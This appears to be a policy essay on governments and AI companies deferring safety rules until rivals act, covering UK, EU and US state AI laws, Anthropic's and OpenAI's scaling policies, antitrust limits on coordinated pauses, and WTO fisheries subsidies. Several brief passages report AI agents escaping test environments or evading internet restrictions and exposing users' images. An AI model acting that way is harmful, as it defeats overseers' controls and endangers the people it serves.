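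The compact would need national laws in any case. Burnham's principles would have developers report incidents and accept independent checks, but a G20 declaration cannot compel a company to do either. Britain will therefore need most of the powers its MPs are asking for even if the talks succeed, and it will need them more if they fail. Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the compact for the same reason. If no country can require testing on its own, and the G20 cannot require it either, companies will be able to refuse it.

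Britain is waiting for the United States. In 2025 ministers reportedly wanted to align with Washington, and in 2026 they need its consent to a compact. The Trump administration is not waiting for Britain, and it worries that American companies will lose ground to China. Britain was in the same position over bank capital rules, except that then it had an American date to wait for. The White House can change course, as it did on testing, so the wait is not hopeless. But the EU and several American states have already acted without waiting for Washington.

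### The EU's wait for technical standards

The EU has also postponed AI rules, but for a different reason. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they affect people's safety or rights in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The duties for most of these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were unfinished, and companies said they could not prepare without them.

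In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start once the standards and other guidance were ready, or by a set date at the latest. In 2026 legislators instead chose fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Companies now know when the duties start, and nobody can delay them by finishing the standards late.

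This is a better deferral than the British one because anyone can check whether a standard exists, and the wait has an end date. But companies help to write the standards, so some of those who gain from delay can influence how long it takes. The Act also lets companies comply by other means, so the lack of standards made compliance harder but not impossible. Legislators could postpone the duties again, as they did three times with aviation. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan go without the protection for another 16 months.

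The EU's duties for developers of the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025. They include reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that how much this achieves depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The EU postponed rules on the use of AI in Europe, which need little help from other countries, but kept rules on frontier developers, which Reynolds thinks no country can impose alone.

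### American states that did not wait for Congress

American states have been told to leave AI to Congress because one common rule is better than fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could still legislate.

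A deferral can end quickly, as it did in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, three months later. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill does not prescribe what standards they should meet. Developers must also report critical incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The law has been in force since January 2026.

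New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. In 2028 it will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

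The three state laws overlap a good deal, though supporters of a federal override can point out that their deadlines and definitions differ. A company that publishes one thorough safety framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and pays for an annual audit will meet most of what all three require. California's law also has a kind of equivalence clause that lets the state accept a federal reporting duty in place of its own. Congress could use it to spare companies duplicate reports without weakening the states' protection.

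A federal law could even be stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from July 2026, says that a bill called the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report events such as the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. On the post's reading, this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did that month. An override would do more harm if Congress removed the state laws without replacing them.

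The states' experience counts against the claim that only an international agreement can bring frontier developers under legal duties. Britain's economy is about the size of California's and more than three times the size of Illinois's. The comparison is imperfect because California is home to several leading developers, and a company cannot easily cut off one American state. It could withhold a model from Britain, and the US government could take its side. That risk is a reason to be careful about a power to block releases, but a much weaker reason to put off a duty to report accidents, which the same companies already have in California and the EU.

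## Judging an AI company's promise that depends on its rivals

California and the EU still leave frontier developers largely free to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. Companies set out those decisions in their safety frameworks, and several frameworks have a clause under which the company keeps a safeguard unless its competitors do without it, or adopts one only if they adopt it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its clause twice since 2023. Each version is public, so anyone can compare what Anthropic promised with what it did later.

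### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models, and committed Anthropic to pausing training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. It made one exception for the behaviour of others. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its limits after consulting governments.

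In October 2024 the company widened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because the risk it added would be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required an emergency; one careless competitor could be enough. Every company could use this reasoning at once, just as many countries could claim that their share of emissions is too small to matter.

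The basic promise lasted another year and a half. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a list of the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to research better security, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models'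 behaviour and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

Anthropic (2026) lists four later revisions on a page last updated on 2 December. Version 3.4, from July, is still current. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it might also pause in cases its clause on rivals does not cover.

Some of Anthropic's earlier changes had nothing to do with rivals. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats at that level did not warrant the protection. A critic told that competition forced a company to weaken its promises should check which of the changes competition can explain.

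### What the clause on rivals requires

The current clause is Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
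| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

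Only the first two scenarios can oblige Anthropic to stop, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and AI doing the research is probably part of the reason. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by nine each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81.

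In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not count progress as crossing the threshold if AI research tools kept it at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to fourfold. Its reason was that the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about summer 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to Appendix A should ask how fast the company thinks progress is now, because its two strictest commitments depend on the answer.

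The clause also leaves a gap. If Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, neither of the first two commitments applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. This may be the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic rewrote its policy with it in mind.

Proving that all competitors are careful is difficult too. If Anthropic were 90 per cent sure that each of four competitors was careful, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only about 66 per cent sure that all four were (0.9⁴). The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It handles its legal duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so a regulator would probably find it hard to enforce Appendix A.

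### Anthropic's argument for not pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This can happen, but it depends on how much the others change their behaviour. Suppose four companies each build a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 7.8 per cent. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 5.9 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other three rises above about 2.7 per cent, a third more than before. That could happen if the pausing company's research had been making its rivals' models safer, or if its customers' money helped the rivals go faster. Anthropic asserts this effect in its introduction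 to the policy but does not estimate its size.

The answer also depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can switch to another company's model, so pausing alone would lose most of its benefit. But if a company fears that its next model will escape or sabotage its work, it removes that risk by not training the model, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic (2026) adds that some safeguards are beyond any one company. It cites the research institute RAND, which concluded that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore could not honestly promise that level of security. But a company that cannot protect a model can still decide not to build it, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. So without the claim about careless rivals, the security argument doesn't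 justify building the model.

Another premise is that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes this "race to the top" in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

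Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can lead by example without being first, although he thinks it has less influence from behind. The premise therefore supports staying close to the frontier more than leading.

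Anthropic's last premise in February 2026 was that government would be slow. It wrote that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little traction with the federal government. This was a fair description of Washington, but Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that AI companies had helped to cause the delay. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic can answer that Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The objection is stronger against companies that lobbied for the ban on state regulation and then cited the lack of regulation.

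Anthropic also gave a reason that does not depend on rivals, which is that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. An agreement with competitors would not solve this problem unless it included better tests.

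### A pause as a warning, and other objections

One objection is that one company's pause can change what others do. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post, describes a scenario where Anthropic has a two-month lead and its safety researchers find that its newest model is unsafe. Appendix A would oblige the company to delay until it could make a strong safety argument or had used up the lead. In the scenario, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day. A warning that costs so much is unusually believable, and governments might act on it, as countries respond to early emissions cuts in Brandt's model. The post also acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that a company under that pressure would probably try the cheapest fixes first.

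A company that considers the disadvantages of pausing alone should also consider the pause's value as a warning. The warning helps only if governments and competitors respond to it, and a competitor might instead see a chance to overtake.

A second complaint is about trust. Supporters had presented the 2023 policy as a firm commitment. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called policies of this kind "pauses done right". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said openly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

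The text supports Karnofsky on the right to revise. But the early clause was for extreme emergencies, and few readers would have counted ordinary competition between companies as one. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It changed the promise before the promise required it to pause. A defender can call this honest, since customers and governments learned of the change in advance, while a critic can call it evidence that the promise would last only as long as the company was willing to keep it.

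GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, leans towards the defence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports and published safety goals, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. This could happen because the race to the top depends on companies copying one another, and they can copy weaker promises just as easily.

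### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses about rivals before Anthropic's latest change. The table compares them by the position each company starts from.

| Clause | Starting position | What others must do to change it | What the company may or must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Create an extreme emergency | May loosen its limits after consulting governments |
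| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Measures recommended to the whole industry | Adopt similar measures, or fail to | May decide on its own adoption accordingly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards required at each level of capability | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company's own plans | Have strong safeguards, or be well behind | Must match those safeguards, or use its lead to delay |

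OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits. The company must confirm that a rival has taken the step and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose we rate protection from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival that releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could lower its protection to a level above 3, if the other conditions allowed it. If every company had the same clause, none could start a race to the bottom, because each could go down only in response to a rival that was already lower. But one company without such a clause can still lead the others to lower their protection towards its level.

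OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if nobody does anything, whereas Anthropic adopts the industry-wide measures only if someone can show that its conditions have been met. When evidence about rivals is poor, OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay and Anthropic's measures go unadopted. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, because adoption may depend on others and the clause doesn't specify which companies, how many or by when. If every developer took that position, each could honestly say it was waiting for the others.

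OpenAI's limits may not last. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting this framework after tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the most serious level of cyberattack capability. A critic should check whether the new rules still oblige OpenAI to announce a change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

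Companies have also offered to stop if others do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI itself would judge which projects were safety-minded. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. That June Anthropic's research institute published a report on AI that builds its own successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

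These offers resemble the assurance game. If the leaders of three companies are sincere, the remaining obstacles are verification, developers in China and the law on agreements between competitors. But Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who believes that some developers will never pause risks little by offering to pause if everyone does, so a critic should ask what each company has done to make that condition achievable.

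### What the companies did in 2026

Employees were among the first to press for action. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They too were relying on an agreement, but they asked for the work that would make one possible.

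OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face hack and the Astra tests as signs of growing risk. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its use of computing power. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) likened the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

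Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination between companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the first step alone, promising evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

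Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations were starting work. So a rival that might have waited responded within weeks of Anthropic moving first. But the measure was fairly easy to adopt, so this is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if the next step delayed a major product. The evaluators also matter for the clauses on rivals, because they could supply the evidence about competitors that Appendix A requires.

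On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. No specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

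Amodei also described what he wanted the law to require of every frontier developer.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei asks of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Require them at all frontier companies |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next one | 14 days, as a trial | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for significantly stronger models |
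| Slowing development | Delays one model by at least six weeks | Let the government block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with capability |
| Testing and risk assessment | Publishes its own risk reports | Mandatory assessments and independent tests |

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capability research shows how far it is prepared to go alone. If a company finishes four frontier models a year, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 56 days, while a 90-day wait adds up to 360. The shorter wait still blocks the fastest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14 days could grow over time. Amodei gave no rule for when, so a critic cannot yet tell whether Anthropic is late in extending the wait. Anthropic has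 set one date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it will publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They wanted a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as its confidence in safety grew. They also proposed common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes that the plan was less detailed than Anthropic's and did not mention government.

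OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare these scores and that the scores miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Companies cannot make promises that depend on one another's capabilities until they have a shared measure that outsiders can check. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace the technology, and harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do so.

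OpenAI also revealed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, after a series of safety incidents, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. In one incident, an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Both companies have therefore shown that they can pause for a while without waiting for anyone else. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent after it announced its delay, although share prices move for many reasons. The collective action argument is much stronger against a pause of a year than against one of six weeks, so a company that uses it should say how long a pause it is arguing against.

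Reactions to Amodei's November plan differed sharply. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei wants to let states set stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Those terms would make the plan less favorable to Anthropic, but large companies can still afford compliance more easily than small ones.

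Safety campaigners thought that Anthropic was doing too little. Nolan reports that on the day the company went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to that kind of AI. Mowshowitz supported much of Amodei's proposed law but doubted that careful management and moderate caution would be enough.

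### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem that a company slowing down alone does not. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less or delay new products can look like a cartel. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

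Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise among themselves. AI companies would try to argue that their case is different, perhaps because they were setting a safety standard. Courts are more tolerant of common standards when the process is open and the rules are no stricter than they need to be.

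The law leaves several other routes open:

- **Acting alone.** A company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did, because the law targets agreements.
- **Publishing a conditional promise.** A company can announce what it will do if others act. The risk grows if rivals reply with matching promises, since a court could treat the exchange as an agreement.
- **Asking for a law.** Competitors may generally petition the government together. They can then all follow the resulting law without having agreed anything among themselves.
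- **Using independent evaluators.** Outsiders can check each company separately and need not pass on its commercial plans.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public statements of support are therefore weak evidence, but a long lawsuit could still discourage companies from discussing safety.

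Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies need legal protection to agree on a common pace but not to improve their own security. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies restrict competition in the name of safety, whereas with guidance they could know in advance which discussions are lawful.

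Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement and state whether the department intends to challenge it. The answer does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, so a company might still want a statute. But a company that says antitrust law prevents it from slowing down should be able to say which agreement it means and whether it has submitted that agreement for review.

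## Putting an end date on the wait

A legislator who cannot tell whether a government or company is waiting sincerely can write the deferral so that it ends by itself.

Suppose a government pays part of its trawlers' fuel bills. It accepts that the payments encourage overfishing, but it wants a common rule first, so that its fleet does not lose out to foreign boats. A deferral that ends by itself would have these parts:

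| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Fixes the day on which the deferral lapses | 1 January 2029 |
| Default | Applies automatically on that day | The fuel payments stop |
| Renewal with reasons | Makes one named person answer for any extension | Only the fisheries minister can extend the deferral, by a year at most, after publishing the reasons |
| Interim measure | Applies from the start | Boat owners report the fuel money they receive and the fish they catch |

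Naming one person matters because a deferral can otherwise go on for years without anyone deciding that it should. British ministers gave several different reasons for postponing their AI bill. Under a renewal rule, one of them would have had to explain on a fixed date what had happened to the previous reason. A useful justification for renewal would cover what the talks have achieved since the last date, how likely an agreement is before the next date, and what harm the extension will do.

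Reporting is a good interim measure because it costs little and gives negotiators facts they would otherwise argue about. A government would also find it hard to claim that counting its own subsidies weakens its negotiating position.

### How much waiting an end date saves

If talks have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year, they take five years on average. With a two-year end date, the government always waits through the first year but has only an 80 per cent chance of waiting through the second, because it does so only if the talks fail in the first. The average wait falls to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 years. With a yearly chance of success p and an end date after T years, the average wait is (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) ÷ p years.

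| Yearly chance of agreement | Average wait with no end date | With a two-year end date | With a five-year end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 1.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.95 years | 4.5 years |

An end date is most useful when the talks are nearly hopeless and makes little difference when they are going well. People can set one without agreeing on how hopeless the talks are, which helps because governments rarely admit their own negotiations are failing.

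A short deadline makes it more likely that talks will not finish in time. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finishing each year, they have a 36 per cent chance of finishing within two years and a 67 per cent chance within five, so under a two-year limit the default will probably apply. A government that thinks the common rule much better than its own default may reasonably choose five years if the harm in the meantime is small. The date should also fall soon after a meeting at which the negotiators can decide.

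### Why the default matters more than the date

Suppose a country with a heavily subsidised fleet would lose 3 units under a proposed common rule. If the talks fail and nothing happens, it loses nothing, so it blocks the rule. A deadline alone does not change this, because the country can let the date pass. But if its main customers will stop buying its fish when the talks fail, and it loses 5 units as a result, it does better to accept the rule.

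The default can also give some countries a reason to let the talks fail. For example, a conservation-minded country might gain 3 units from the common rule but 4 from the import ban. The default works best when each side likes it a little less than the probable compromise. If no such default exists, a government can at least choose one that protects the public while talks continue.

International bodies struggle to adopt strong defaults because a country that would lose from one can refuse to agree. A single government avoids this problem by writing the default into its own law.

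### The fishing agreement that may end in 2029

Governments have set two deadlines for limiting fishing subsidies, and only the second specified what would happen if they missed it. They provide about $22 billion a year in harmful subsidies, largely to industrial fleets, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *3 core elements could help improve historic fishing deal* (2026). Talks on limiting these subsidies began in 2001 at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members and normally decides by consensus. In 2015 the United Nations set 2020 as the target year for banning subsidies that contribute to overfishing and oversized fleets, and for ending those that support illegal fishing. Governments missed the target and faced no consequences.

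In June 2022 ministers split the problem and adopted the easier part, the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies. It bans members' subsidies for boats that fish illegally, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the aim is to rebuild them), and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It leaves out the wider subsidies for fuel, new boats and running costs that allow fleets to grow too large. Ministers promised to keep negotiating on those.

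The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of WTO members had accepted it. Article 12, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), gives members four years from that date to adopt "comprehensive disciplines", meaning fuller rules. If they don't, the agreement "shall stand immediately terminated" unless the WTO's General Council, on which every member sits, decides otherwise. No other WTO agreement on trade in goods has such a clause, according to *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) by the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries.

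The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* says the clause was meant to maintain momentum towards a more ambitious agreement. This can work on a country that values the 2022 agreement but dislikes the wider deal. Suppose the 2022 agreement is worth 2 units to such a country and the wider deal would leave it 1 unit worse off. Without Article 12, it can block the wider deal and keep its 2 units. With Article 12, blocking leaves it with nothing in 2029, while accepting leaves it with 1.

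The clause has the opposite effect on a country that dislikes both agreements. In the next table, the opponent loses 1 unit from the 2022 agreement and another 3 from the wider deal. The supporter gains the same amounts.

| Outcome | Supporter of the rules | Opponent of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 agreement and wider deal | 4 | −4 |
| 2022 agreement only | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Article 12 raises what the opponent saves by blocking the wider deal from 3 units to 4, because the 2022 agreement ends too. If the talks fail, the supporter is left with 0 instead of 1, so it has more reason to accept a weak deal. The threat therefore puts pressure mainly on those who want rules.

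A weak deal might be enough to save the agreement. The ministers' negotiating mandate called for "comprehensive and effective" rules, but Article 12 leaves out the word "effective". Members also need only adopt the wider deal by September 2029, not ratify it. The 2022 agreement took effect 39 months after it was adopted. At that pace, a deal adopted at the deadline would not bind anyone until about December 2032.

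### Where the second round of talks stands

In July 2025 India, the United States and several other members opposed the draft of the wider deal, according to Third World Network, and the talks stopped. That September the United States announced that it would not negotiate from the draft. When ministers met in Cameroon in March 2026, they asked for recommendations by their next conference, in 2028. Kristen Hopewell, a trade policy specialist at the University of British Columbia, called this "kicking the can down the road" (Mongabay, *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting*, 2026). She named the United States, India and Indonesia as the three countries blocking agreement.

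Their objections differ, and two of them conflict. The United States now opposes any preferential treatment for developing countries, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*. Mohan Krishnan, a former Indian government fisheries scientist, told SeafoodSource that India needs a 25-year transition period for developing countries. A concession that satisfied India would therefore make the text harder for the United States to accept. Indonesia argues that the draft violates its rights over its own waters under the law of the sea.

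The 2029 deadline puts different pressure on these three countries. Indonesia has not ratified the 2022 agreement, so it has no obligations or direct benefits under it to lose. India ratified in the summer of 2026, and its commerce ministry said the agreement would reduce illegal industrial fishing and help Indian exporters. India now has something to lose, though Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026) argues that it has kept its full leverage in the wider talks. The United States has ratified, and its State Department says it still supports a "meaningful outcome".

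Informal meetings resumed in autumn 2026, and formal negotiations should restart in 2027. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that the chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, expects subsidies for fishing in distant waters to take up much of 2027. Members had earlier disagreed over whether stricter rules for distant-water fleets should start at 2 or 4 per cent of the world's catch. Forty-two members, which account for almost a fifth of the marine catch, had still not accepted the 2022 agreement.

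If the talks fail, the General Council could keep the agreement in force only by consensus, so one member's objection could end it. In July 2025 one member proposed separating the agreement's survival from the wider talks, but many others thought the idea could wait until the 2028 conference or later, according to the South Centre. Deleting Article 12 would also require a formal amendment and ratification by at least two-thirds of members. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in 2026 ended without decisions on reform, and that the WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic trade had lapsed. Members had repeatedly renewed that moratorium since 1998, so a WTO default can take effect even after a long run of renewals.

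Xuefei Shi, a researcher affiliated with Norway's Chr. Michelsen Institute, told SeafoodSource that a collapse would strengthen the existing distant-water fishing powers. He thinks small-scale fisheries in countries such as India and Indonesia would lose the most. If he is right, two of the countries blocking the deal are risking the livelihoods they say they want to protect.

The South Centre gives the best argument for keeping some kind of termination clause. It regards the 2022 agreement as unbalanced, because large subsidisers with good scientific data can keep paying subsidies while poorer countries face heavy reporting duties. An end date stops a partial rule like this from becoming permanent. But a clause could have done this with less risk by keeping the ban on subsidies for illegal fishing and letting only the disputed parts expire.

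The agreement's reporting duties already work as an interim measure. Each member had a year to describe its fishing rules and how it was carrying out the bans, and must list every year the boats it has found fishing illegally. By 29 October 2026, 28 members had submitted 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Even if the EU's reports count for all 27 of its states, fewer than half of the members that had accepted the agreement had reported anything. Members don't have to investigate illegal fishing, so a short list may mean that a member's fleet fished legally or that its government did not check.

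### A rule that applies now and gives way later

Under an equivalence clause, the national rule applies during the talks and stays in force if they fail, so nobody can escape the rule by blocking the talks.

Under the clause in California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer can follow instead of the state's rule on reporting critical safety incidents. According to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the federal reporting standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to provide for reports to California.

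A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare this to the office. It then complies with the state's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and a breach of the federal standard is also a breach of California law. This arrangement could give legal force to otherwise voluntary federal guidance. If the federal standard later stops meeting the two conditions, the office must revoke the designation, and the state's own deadlines apply again.

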